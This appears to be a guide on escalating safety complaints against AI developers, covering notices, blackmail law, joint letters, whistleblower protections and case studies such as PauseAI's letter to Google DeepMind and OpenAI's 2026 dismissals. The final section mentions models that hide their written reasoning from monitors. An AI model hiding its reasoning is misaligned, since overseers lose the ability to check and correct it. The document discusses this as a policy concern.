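A threat can make a developer less willing to agree. If the developer feels insulted, or worries that giving in will invite more threats, its loss from agreeing may rise from 4 to 6. At p = 0.5 and L = 10, its expected loss from refusing is 5, so it then refuses a request it would have accepted from a critic who was equally likely to publish but had asked more politely. Baron and Diermeier's model includes companies that refuse on principle to yield to coercion, and they point out that firms that activists often target may benefit from a reputation for toughness. Activists often target the leading AI developers. A critic can make agreement easier by letting the developer change course without admitting that it was forced to, for example by leaving it to announce the change in its own words.

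A critic who threatens to publish can also lose access to the developer. That loss lasts beyond the dispute, so a critic who depends on access has reason to hesitate before mentioning publication over something small. The employee who receives the note may also suffer if colleagues blame them for encouraging the critic.

A developer warned that criticism is coming may publish first. Levit quotes a May 2012 letter from the hedge fund Elliott Management to the board of the software company BMC. Elliott wrote that after it opened a dialogue with BMC's management, the company responded with a press release and a poison pill, a defence that makes it costly for an investor to build up a larger stake. An AI developer could publish a vague blog post about an "update on our approach to testing", so that the critic's post a week later looks like old news. The critic should have a draft ready before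 giving a date. Sometimes the developer publishes first by releasing the document the critic asked for, which resolves the complaint.

The developer may also have little to lose. A company that reads hostile posts about itself every day will barely notice one more, unless it contains something new. L is only the damage that this critic's post adds. RAN had this difficulty with timber companies, which had no brands that the public knew, so it went to their customers, including Home Depot and the copy-shop chain Kinko's. The timber company Boise Cascade agreed to stop logging in old forests after it faced losing a share of that market. A critic of an AI developer could similarly consider who might be troubled by the facts, such as researchers the company is trying to hire or a hospital that uses its model.

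### Threatening to publish or giving a date

The formal letter in the example contains an explicit threat with an assurance attached. The signatories could instead give a neutral notice:

> On 17 November we will publish a comparison of the test reports that AI developers have released this year. We say in our draft that yours is missing. If you publish it by 10 November, we will describe what it contains.

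Here the critic publishes regardless of what the developer does, so p and q are both 1. The original formula seems to predict a refusal, but only because it treats all criticism as equally harmful. A comparison that lists the report as missing might do the developer 8 units of harm, while one that describes it might do only 1. Publishing the report therefore avoids 7 units of harm, and the developer should do so if the burden of publishing is 4. The notice has an effect because the content of the criticism depends on what the developer does.

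A critic can give neutral notice that they will publish however the developer responds. The developer then has no reason to suspect a bluff, because publication doesn't depend on a refusal. The notice is less insulting than a threat, and an official who receives it can tell colleagues about an upcoming publication without having to report a threat. The critic also avoids making a promise of silence that they may later regret.

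A neutral notice that a post is coming works badly when the post would say much the same whatever the developer does. If a critic plans to say that the company should not be building such models at all, the company has no reason to publish a test report first. An explicit threat is stronger in that case, provided the critic is willing to drop the post. A threat is also stronger when the developer mainly wants to keep the subject out of public discussion, since only a promise of silence offers that. The shareholder studies don't compare the two wordings, so the choice between them rests on reasoning. For a missing document or a factual error, the neutral notice is usually better.

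The critic needs to give the developer a deadline. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on strategy, explains that without one, people told to change what they are doing can undermine the demand by delaying. The notes criticise Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis. When the Soviet side promised information "in due course", he replied that he was prepared to wait until hell froze over. Waiting would have given the Soviet Union time to finish installing its missiles.

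### Where pressure becomes blackmail

Baron and Diermeier call an activist campaign "similar to extortion", because it leaves the company worse off than if the activist had never appeared. Their comparison is economic. Whether a campaign is extortion in law depends largely on what the critic asks for and what they threaten to do.

In England and Wales, the Theft Act 1968 defines blackmail as an unwarranted demand with menaces, made with a view to gain or with intent to cause loss. Gain and loss mean money or other property, and the gain can be for someone else, so demanding a donation to charity can still be blackmail. A demand is unwarranted unless the person making it believes they have reasonable grounds for it and that the menaces are a proper way to back it up. The truth of the threatened revelation is not a complete defence.

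Asking only for a change of conduct makes a charge of blackmail much less likely, but doesn't rule it out. In January 2009 an English court jailed seven activists from Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty for conspiring to blackmail companies that did business with an animal-testing laboratory. The activists wanted the companies to cut ties with the laboratory and did not ask for money for themselves. Their methods included hoax bombs and false accusations of child abuse, which are far more extreme than sending a dated letter about a test report.

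The Hobbs Act, a US federal law, defines extortion as obtaining someone's property, with their consent, through the wrongful use of force, violence or fear. In *Sekhar v. United States* (2013), an investor was accused of threatening to reveal a government lawyer's alleged affair unless the lawyer changed a recommendation about investing in the investor's fund. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the recommendation was not property that he could obtain from the lawyer. The court distinguished extortion from coercion, which means forcing someone to do or not do something and which states can punish separately. New York's coercion law covers some threats to publicise a claim, true or false, that would expose a person to hatred, contempt or ridicule.

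The US constitution also protects a good deal of public pressure. In *Organization for a Better Austin v. Keefe* (1971), the Supreme Court lifted an order that had stopped a Chicago community group from handing out leaflets about an estate agent's practices. The group wanted him to sign an agreement to stop soliciting business in its neighbourhood. The court held that speech does not lose its protection just because it is meant to influence someone's conduct. A critic who asks a developer to keep a published promise, and says they will write truthfully about the breach if it doesn't, is much closer to the leafleters than to the investor.

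A demand for payment for silence looks like blackmail in almost any legal system, however good the original complaint. So does a demand for a job, a consulting contract, a research grant or free computing time, whether for the critic or for a friend. If the developer offers any of these during the dispute, the critic should decline, or at least put off discussing it until the dispute is over. Even if no prosecutor would be interested, the offer would give the developer an easy way to discredit the complaint. A reward under a published bug bounty programme is different because the company has set the terms in advance, but the critic must not demand a larger reward for keeping quiet. An employee with a separate claim for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal should leave it to a lawyer and keep it out of the safety letter.

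The threat should concern the same subject as the request. A critic can say they will publish the facts about the missing test report, but should never mention an executive's private life. They should also avoid offering to keep quiet about a crime. A separate US federal statute makes it an offence to demand money or anything else of value for not reporting a breach of federal law. A critic who believes the developer has broken the law should take advice about reporting it and leave it out of the bargaining. Laws differ between countries and between US states, so the critic should have a lawyer read any letter that makes publication depend on the developer's answer before sending it.

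## Going public with a post, then a joint letter

Once the private deadline has passed, the critic should usually publish a post first and organise a joint letter only if the post isn't enough. A post sets out evidence that a stranger can check, while a joint letter adds little evidence but shows how many people support a request and who they are. The most useful signatories, such as well-known researchers, will want to read the evidence in the post before they sign. Mistakes in a post are also easier to correct. If 200 people have signed a letter with a wrong date in it, the organiser has to go back to all of them or change a text they have already signed.

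### When to go straight to the joint letter

In some disputes, everyone knows what a company plans to do, but nobody knows how many of its staff object. A joint letter can show that many do, which one person's post can't. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes staff who thought the US government was playing their employers off against each other over military AI. They said this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

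A joint letter can also put pressure on a company through the number of people who sign it. In November 2023, about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The board could have ignored the same threat from one engineer. An employee who can't safely post alone may have to wait until others will sign with them.

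A joint letter is a poor way to start when the case rests on something only one person has seen. The other signatories would be vouching for a claim they can't check, and a journalist who calls a few of them will find that out.

### Publishing the post

In the example of the missing test report, the signatories told the board that they would publish if the report had not appeared by 17 November. About a week before that date, they should send a final notice:

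> On 18 November we plan to publish a post about the missing test report, unless the full report is online by the end of 17 November. The post makes these factual claims. Section 4 of your policy promises a report with every major release. You announced the 1 September model as a major release. There was no report on your website this morning. We wrote to your policy team on 22 September and to your board on 7 October, and have received an acknowledgement but no answer. Please tell us by 16 November if any of this is wrong. If you send a statement of up to 200 words, we will print all of it. May we also quote your message of 2 October?

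The notice lists the claims but leaves out the draft, because the developer can correct a date but can't change the conclusion. A list is also quicker to check. If the developer gives a new reason for refusing, the critics can use their one postponement to check it. If the developer only asks for more time to "align internally", they publish on the 18th.

The critics ask to quote the developer's reply because they promised in their private note not to quote it without asking. If the developer says no, they can still report in the post that they received an acknowledgement on 2 October. Before publishing, they should check every earlier message for similar promises. If confidential material shows that a claim in the post is misleading, they have to drop the claim, since keeping a secret doesn't entitle them to publish something they know to be wrong.

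The post can open with the broken promise and the evidence for it, followed by the request. Each claim should link to an archived copy of its source so that readers can check it even if the developer edits its own pages. A few dated lines are enough to record the private contact. The developer's statement should appear beside the claim it answers. If the statement is wrong, the critics can print it in full and give the evidence against it. If the developer gave no statement, the critics should mention that they asked for one and when.

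Errors will turn up anyway. The critics should correct them at the top of the post, with the date, and tell the developer they have done so. They should be strict about this because a company's own staff can spot a mistake faster than anyone, and Wiblin thinks those staff are the readers the company worries about most.

### Organising the joint letter

If the post has changed nothing after a few weeks, the critics can turn its request into a joint letter. The letter should still make only one request, because every addition gives some potential signatory a reason not to sign.

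Stronger wording also means fewer people will sign. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes a trade-off between what a letter can say and who will sign it. An organiser can test a particular letter by showing the text privately to ten or twenty people and asking each what would stop them from signing. These first signatories should include people the developer will find hard to dismiss, such as a former employee who worked on the tests or a customer. After that round the text has to stay fixed, or people's names will appear under sentences they never read. The organiser should also expect a leak and have the post and the evidence ready to publish early.

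Identity checks protect everyone on the list, because one fake name can discredit the real ones. The Leiden Declaration, which collects signatures online, emails each person a single-use link that expires after 20 minutes. It asks people to use an institutional address if they have one, and can then show a verified-email badge beside their name. This works well for professors, but an employee who receives the link at a work address leaves a record in the employer's mail system that they are signing. Staff of the developer should use a private address and prove where they work another way, such as by having a colleague the organiser already knows vouch for them.

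Anonymous signers need the same check, but the organiser should store the proof separately from the signature list, let as few people as possible see it, and delete it on a date announced beforehand. The public list can then show "Anonymous" and an employer. Naming the employer could identify someone at a company with a dozen staff, so the organiser should ask each anonymous signer whether to include it.

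Finally, the letter needs a follow-up date. A closing line such as "On 15 January we will publish the company's answer, or report that it has not given one" gives journalists a reason to come back and the signatories something to do. Without a date, several hundred people may sign without agreeing on what they will do next.

### The Midas Project and Cognition

The Midas Project, a US nonprofit that presses AI companies to regulate themselves, chose Cognition for its first major campaign in 2024. Cognition was a young startup valued at $2 billion that made Devin, a coding agent that could browse the web and run the code it wrote. The Midas Project said in its launch post on the Effective Altruism Forum that, as far as it could tell, Cognition had not published any safety policy. It asked the company to release one based on evaluations, as the leading developers had.

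The group emailed Cognition and got no reply, then launched the post, a petition and a social media campaign together. The post doesn't give the dates or recipients of the emails, so readers can't tell whether Cognition ignored a serious inquiry for two months or missed some messages to a general inbox.

The request was otherwise a good one, because it asked for one thing and anyone could check whether the company had done it. "Industry-standard" pointed to existing policies as a model, although a thin document that copied their headings could have met the request too. The launch post set no deadline. The founder wrote that the group did not plan to let up until it won, so Cognition knew what would end the campaign but had little reason to act in any particular week.

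Forum readers questioned the choice of target. One argued that Cognition built its product on other companies' models, so a campaign about the worst risks should target the companies that train those models. The campaign's founder largely agreed about where the risks lay but said that beating a big company takes more resources than a new group has. Cognition, the founder argued, made risky systems, lagged on safety and was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". Animal advocates had also started with small targets, campaigning against local restaurants that served foie gras before moving up to McDonald's.

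Another reader doubted that consumer pressure would work on a company that sells to businesses, and suggested reaching its employees, investors and regulators. The founder replied that catering firms, which also sell to institutions, had been among the easiest targets for animal groups, because losing one university contract hurts a firm more than losing many individual customers. The reader conceded this point, and the founder accepted the advice about employees, which fits the little that is known about AI companies.

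It isn't clear that the campaign succeeded. Cognition's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated on 15 January 2026, sets rules for how customers may use Devin and the company's other products, not for how the company evaluates its own systems, and nothing connects it to the campaign. A small company may be easier to persuade, but a private startup with few outside observers can also ignore a petition without anyone noticing.

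### PauseAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. The year before, it had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a dated evidence file, quotes two of them. Developers would assess a model's risks before deploying it, and would explain how governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. PauseAI is a campaign group that wants a moratorium on the most advanced AI development. The file, together with an account by the magazine TIME, gives most of the sequence:

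| Date in 2025 | Question or request | What Google did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | None yet | Released the model to the public with no safety report |
| 3 April | TechCrunch asked why there was no report | Called the release "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune asked whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model | Did not answer, but said it had tested the model internally |
| 16 April | None | Published a short model card that didn't mention outside testers |
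| 28 April | None | Expanded the card to 17 pages and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| 30 June | PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office | No reply mentioned in the later letter |
| 29 August | Parliamentarians wrote to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind | Said it was keeping its commitments, and named three outside testers |

Journalists made the private contact in this record, and PauseAI's file doesn't mention any approach by the group itself. Skipping the private step was defensible, because the complaint rested largely on published documents and Google had already declined to answer the press. The first commitments in dispute were public too. Fortune (2025) pointed out in April that Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models.

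PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) calls the protest the group's biggest yet, and PauseAI lists 129 attendees. The organisers asked Google to define "deployment" so that it covers any model the public can use, publish a timetable for future safety reports, and state for each model which government agencies and outside groups tested it and when. Two months later, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) repeated the three requests word for word. Keeping them the same was wise, since Google could not complain that the demand had grown.

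PauseAI's volunteers recruited the signatories by emailing their own representatives. The published list has 63 names, although the press reported 60. Fourteen were members of the House of Commons and 22 sat in the House of Lords, including a former defence secretary. The other 27 belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories came from more than ten parties, which made it hard to dismiss the letter as one party's cause, but only 14 of the 650 members of the Commons signed it. PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group had picked Google for its proximity. Other developers had also published late or not at all, but DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where British politicians' opinions count for more.

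Google replied through the press. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports a spokesperson's statement that the company was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers". Google told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and that it had given the model to UK AISI only after the March release.

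That admission was more damaging than anything in the letter. The signatories had complained that Google refused to say whether the institute was involved, but by the day of publication Google had said so. If PauseAI had sent a final notice with a direct question, it might have learned the timing first and built the letter around it. Asking would have taken one email, though Google might equally have ignored a protest group while answering a magazine.

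The signatories also made a small mistake in writing that the model card appeared "a month later". PauseAI's own file dates it to 16 April, 22 days after release. In that file, PauseAI also makes its charge more carefully, accusing Google of breaking the spirit of its commitment on testing and the explicit terms of its commitment to explain outside involvement. The signatories cite the commitment on outside involvement too, but they don't draw this distinction, and they also complain that no safety report came with the release. A defender of Google could answer that its promise to report publicly on its models set no date. The complaint about outside involvement was harder to rebut, because Google had not answered a direct question about it.

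Google answered part of the third request, for one model. The statements that TIME and Nolan quote contain no timetable and no new definition of deployment. Because the letter made three requests, the company could supply some names and leave the other two requests unanswered, though it might also have answered a single request only in part. The letter closed with "We await your response" but set no date for a reply, so it did not commit the signatories to checking what was missing.

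Google also had reason to doubt that agreement would end the campaign. PauseAI says on its protest page that its ultimate goal is a moratorium, and Miller told TIME that company pledges should be replaced by "real regulation". PauseAI was right to be open about this, though doing so weakened any assurance it could offer Google.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest joint letter by AI workers. It warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. It asked only that the US government back international work on technical and political tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

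The letter launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The later total of 1,386 was only 22 per cent higher, so most of the support was in place on the first day. Bloomberg reported that the letter was circulating before it came out, a leak that anyone recruiting on this scale has to expect. The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

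The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the launch-day list in *Pacing the Frontier*. The list has 867 named entries and 267 anonymous ones. The signatories included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Korbak and colleagues reported a later OpenAI count of 394. Nearly a quarter of the launch-day signatories withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed. Some may have disliked publicity in general, but an organiser who decides anonymity is unnecessary because company leaders support the letter would lose people like them.

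The wording explains much of the turnout. Thezvi points out that the drafters asked for preparations, which let people sign whether or not they thought it was time to slow down. They also wrote "pacing" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not describe the worst dangers. The signatories' published comments show how much they disagreed. The Decoder quotes OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam, who didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking.

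Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the signatories' employers, then endorsed the letter. Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), while Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. According to thezvi, OpenAI said that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman also told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

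A developer could support this request because somebody else would have to act, and agreeing required almost nothing of the company that week. The signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that binds every competitor would relieve that pressure, so developers might even gain from it. A letter such as "A Right to Warn", in which current and former staff asked the developers themselves to change, offers them no such relief.

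The number of signatures is therefore a poor guide to how many employees would sign a demand that their own employer refuses. A critic who organises a letter against one developer and expects 394 names from OpenAI will be disappointed. But employees who signed know which colleagues share some of their concerns, which can help them find ten people for a narrower request.

The endorsements are also useful because they put the companies on record. The letter named no agency and set no date, so it can't by itself show whether anyone has acted. A critic could write privately to OpenAI and ask what it has contributed to the tools it hoped to help develop, and when it will publish a first result. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, had already supplied a next request in his comment on the letter. He wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily,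 before the government got involved. That request would take staff time and perhaps limit the developers' freedom, and their answers would reveal more than their endorsements did.

### When the developer's lawyers respond

Public criticism can bring a legal response even when every fact is right. In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project. Jason Kwon cited the lawsuit with Elon Musk and possible ties to competitors, but he gave these reasons for Encode. Companies in litigation seek evidence from outsiders, and a subpoena is not an accusation, but it is harder to see why that lawsuit would require information about The Midas Project's contacts with journalists and lawmakers. The episode didn't end all cooperation. A year later, OpenAI endorsed Pacing the Frontier, which Encode had helped to organise.

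A friendly reader had raised the question about competitors with The Midas Project in 2024. The reader couldn't find out from its website who ran or funded it, and said that for all anyone knew it might be a competitor of Cognition. The founder replied that the group was a nonprofit whose finances would appear in public filings, and that he wanted to protect contributors because such work could make powerful enemies. Both concerns are reasonable. A group can name its leaders and large funders when it launches and still keep volunteers' names private, which leaves less for a hostile lawyer to discover.

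A subpoena may also give the developer's lawyers material that the critics never meant to publish, including their rule about triggers, their arguments over wording and their jokes about the chief executive. The names behind the anonymous signatures are the most sensitive part, and protecting them is the best reason to delete records of identity checks on a fixed schedule. Once a subpoena arrives or looks likely, deleting anything it might cover can be a crime, so the schedule has to be in place from the start and a lawyer should approve it. A small group should find that lawyer before it publishes and set aside money for a few weeks of searching its own files.

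## What employees risk at each step

An employee can lose their job over the private note, because the person who reads it may have a say in their pay, their projects and whether they stay. An outside critic usually risks little before publishing. Employees can use the same four steps, but they have to plan around a contract, often shares or a visa, and laws that protect only some disclosures.

Most of what employees know about a developer's models is confidential. Anyone can point out that a promised test report is missing from a website. But an employee who has seen an internal message explaining its absence has to leave that message out of a public post, and may struggle to prove that the post doesn't draw on it.

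A developer keeps influence over former employees who hold its shares, because they may depend on its goodwill for years if they want to sell those shares in its tender offers.

Immigration status can make dismissal much more serious. In the United States, someone on an employer-sponsored visa such as the H-1B generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. An employee in that position may reasonably stop at the internal steps and let a colleague with permanent residence sign anything public.

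Retaliation is also hard to prove. Most US employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, so the employee has to show that the dismissal was for an illegal reason. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her former colleagues have to decide whether to speak up without knowing who is right.

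### The EU's ladder

The EU Whistleblower Directive (2019/1937) sets out something close to an escalation ladder, covering internal reports to the employer, external reports to a public authority, and public disclosure. It protects people, including former employees, contractors, trainees and job applicants, who learn of a breach of certain EU laws through their work. The protection applies even if their report turns out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true.

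An employer must acknowledge an internal report within seven days. It then has up to three months to give feedback, which means telling the employee what it has done or plans to do, and why. An authority that receives an external report has the same deadlines, but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. Employees may go to the authority without telling their employer first.

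The conditions for going public are stricter. The employee must normally have reported to an authority, either directly or after an internal report, and have seen no appropriate action within the time limit. The ladder in this reference goes from private note to formal letter to public post without a report to an authority, so an employee who followed it could lose the Directive's protection at the last step.

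If the missing test report breaks a law the Directive covers, and an employee reports it through the company's official channel on 22 September, the company has until 29 September to acknowledge the employee's report and until 29 December to give feedback. If nothing useful happens and the employee then goes to an authority, they may have to wait until about the start of April before publishing. If they went straight to the authority on 22 September, they would normally still have to wait until late December. The outside critics in the example publish on 18 November.

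The Directive allows an employee to publish sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. It also allows this if reporting externally would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. A court may later disagree about how urgent the danger was, so an employee should get a lawyer's opinion before relying on either exception.

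The Directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, under Article 87 of the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must, among other duties, evaluate those models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An employee who discovers a skipped evaluation can report it to the company or to the European Commission's AI Office, which runs an anonymous reporting channel. The Directive also treats technically lawful conduct as a breach if it defeats the purpose of the rules. But an employee has no breach to report if the concern is that the whole industry is moving too fast, or that the employer has broken only a voluntary promise.

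If an employer punishes someone for a protected report, the employee has to show that they reported a breach and then suffered harm. The Directive then shifts the burden of proof to the employer, which has to prove that it acted for another reason. Employees can't sign these rights away in a contract. Each EU country implements the Directive through its own law, so the details vary. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters depend on separate British legislation, and the Directive may not protect employees in California.

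### SB 53 and the federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who work for developers of the most powerful models and whose job includes assessing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who tests models for biological risks qualifies, but a salesperson who sees the results probably doesn't, and neither does an outside contractor. An older California law protects employees more generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to a government agency or to someone with authority over them.

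Under SB 53, an employee may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. Employees can also report breaches of SB 53 itself without showing a danger on that scale. The law requires the largest developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and to publish a report with each new frontier model. The missing test report could therefore be a reportable breach even though nobody has been hurt.

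California's SB 53 protects reports to a manager, a colleague with power to investigate, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not a public post or a message to a safety nonprofit. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, so staff can regularly judge whether anything is happening.

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. The main proposal is Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, which would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Luskin writes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that they would have to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. According to the National Whistleblower Center, the bill would protect reports of security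 lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, breaches of federal law connected with AI, and failures to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

The last category would help employees whose concern isn't about anything illegal. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face attack as an example. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw the attack and warned a government body, since US protections for private-sector staff generally cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. They add that courts have not read "substantial and specific danger" as requiring a catastrophe.

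The bill would not protect someone who went to the press. AIWI's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) recommends protecting public disclosure when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would bring the bill closer to the EU's ladder. AIWI also wants the bill to bar confidentiality and non-disparagement terms that impede reporting. The text published by the U.S. Congress protects "any lawful act" of providing information, so an employee who broke the law to obtain documents might not be protected.

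| | Who can report | What they can report | Whom they can tell | Protection for a public post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive, applied to the AI Act | People who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer or authority | Yes, usually after an external report |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, state attorney general, federal authorities | No |
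| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees, contractors | AI security lapses, breaches of federal law, unaddressed dangers | Employer or government | No |

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The House version went to a committee in May 2025, but the committee had not begun to revise or vote on it by 26 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bills that haven't passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats won majorities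 in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so they will control the committees that would consider a new version.

Another bill could weaken Californian employees' existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as risk transparency and incident reporting. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor, said the Act would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If it displaced SB 53's publication duties, employees would have fewer breaches of state law to report, even if California's ban on retaliation survived. In November, Trahan proposed keeping state laws that are more protective.

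### OpenAI's exit agreements

An exit agreement can bar departing employees from the public steps of the ladder. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, believing that refusal could cost him nearly $2 million in vested shares. Vox reported in May of that year that the agreement also forbade signatories from revealing that it existed.

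A former employee who signed OpenAI's exit agreement could still write privately to a friend at the company, but could not publish a critical post or sign a critical joint letter. They also couldn't explain their silence, so outsiders might have assumed they had no complaints. Anyone who refused to give up those steps risked losing their shares as a direct penalty.

After Vox's report, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that it should never have had a provision allowing it to, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained similar provisions and had his signature. Within about a week of the first report, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and would release former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had made the promise. It also told them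 it would not cancel their vested equity. When the senators asked two months later about access to share sales, OpenAI did not settle whether it could still penalize former employees by restricting that access.

Publicity seems to have worked unusually fast here. But the request was easy to grant, because by its own account OpenAI had never used the power it was giving up, and keeping the terms could have made it harder to recruit. The case is weaker evidence about whether a week of bad press would lead a company to make a harder change, such as delaying a model.

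### "A Right to Warn"

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six withheld their names, including everyone who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

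"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" called on AI developers to accept four principles. A developer would not ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested equity. It would set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. It would let staff discuss risks openly, provided they protected trade secrets. Finally, it would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

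The signatories agreed that staff should use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public. Their proposal resembles the EU's ladder, but it would cover lawful risks as well as breaches of law, and employees could take their concerns to independent experts. However, the letter set no time limits and didn't define when a process had failed. An employee could honestly think that three months of silence was failure while the employer insisted it was still investigating.

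Developers have since adopted parts of the first two principles. Later in 2024, OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy that prohibits retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to approach government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic provided for anonymous internal reports of breaches of that policy and promised not to use non-disparagement terms to stop people from publicly raising safety concerns. SB 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel.

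Neither policy included a promise to protect an employee who published confidential information after everything else had failed. Accepting the fourth principle would be a much bigger concession for a developer than setting up a hotline, because the developer would have to give up some control over its secrets, including commercially valuable ones, and accept someone else's judgement about when its own process had failed.

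A newer arrangement at Anthropic gives some staff clearer permission to talk to outsiders. In October 2026 the company announced that people from METR would get "employee-like access", including office space and internal systems, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation reprinted by Hindustan Times. Anthropic said employees should share information with METR, except in certain categories such as model architectures, the internal designs of its models. Employees can therefore tell in advance which conversations the company allows, though the arrangement doesn't permit them to go public.

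### The October 2026 dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni worked on AI safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni were especially concerned about "monitorability", which largely depends on whether people can read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In August 2026 Balesni and others proposed that developers agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. By his account, he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

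On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began investigating the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and all three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. OpenAI dismissed them a week after the phone checks.

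On 1 October, OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. In a fuller statement on 9 October, reproduced by Financial Express, OpenAI referred to a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had described. It said "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns", but did not publish details of the breach, saying it generally kept individual employment matters private.

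The researchers dispute the reasons. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express. Balesni said he had also been told that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

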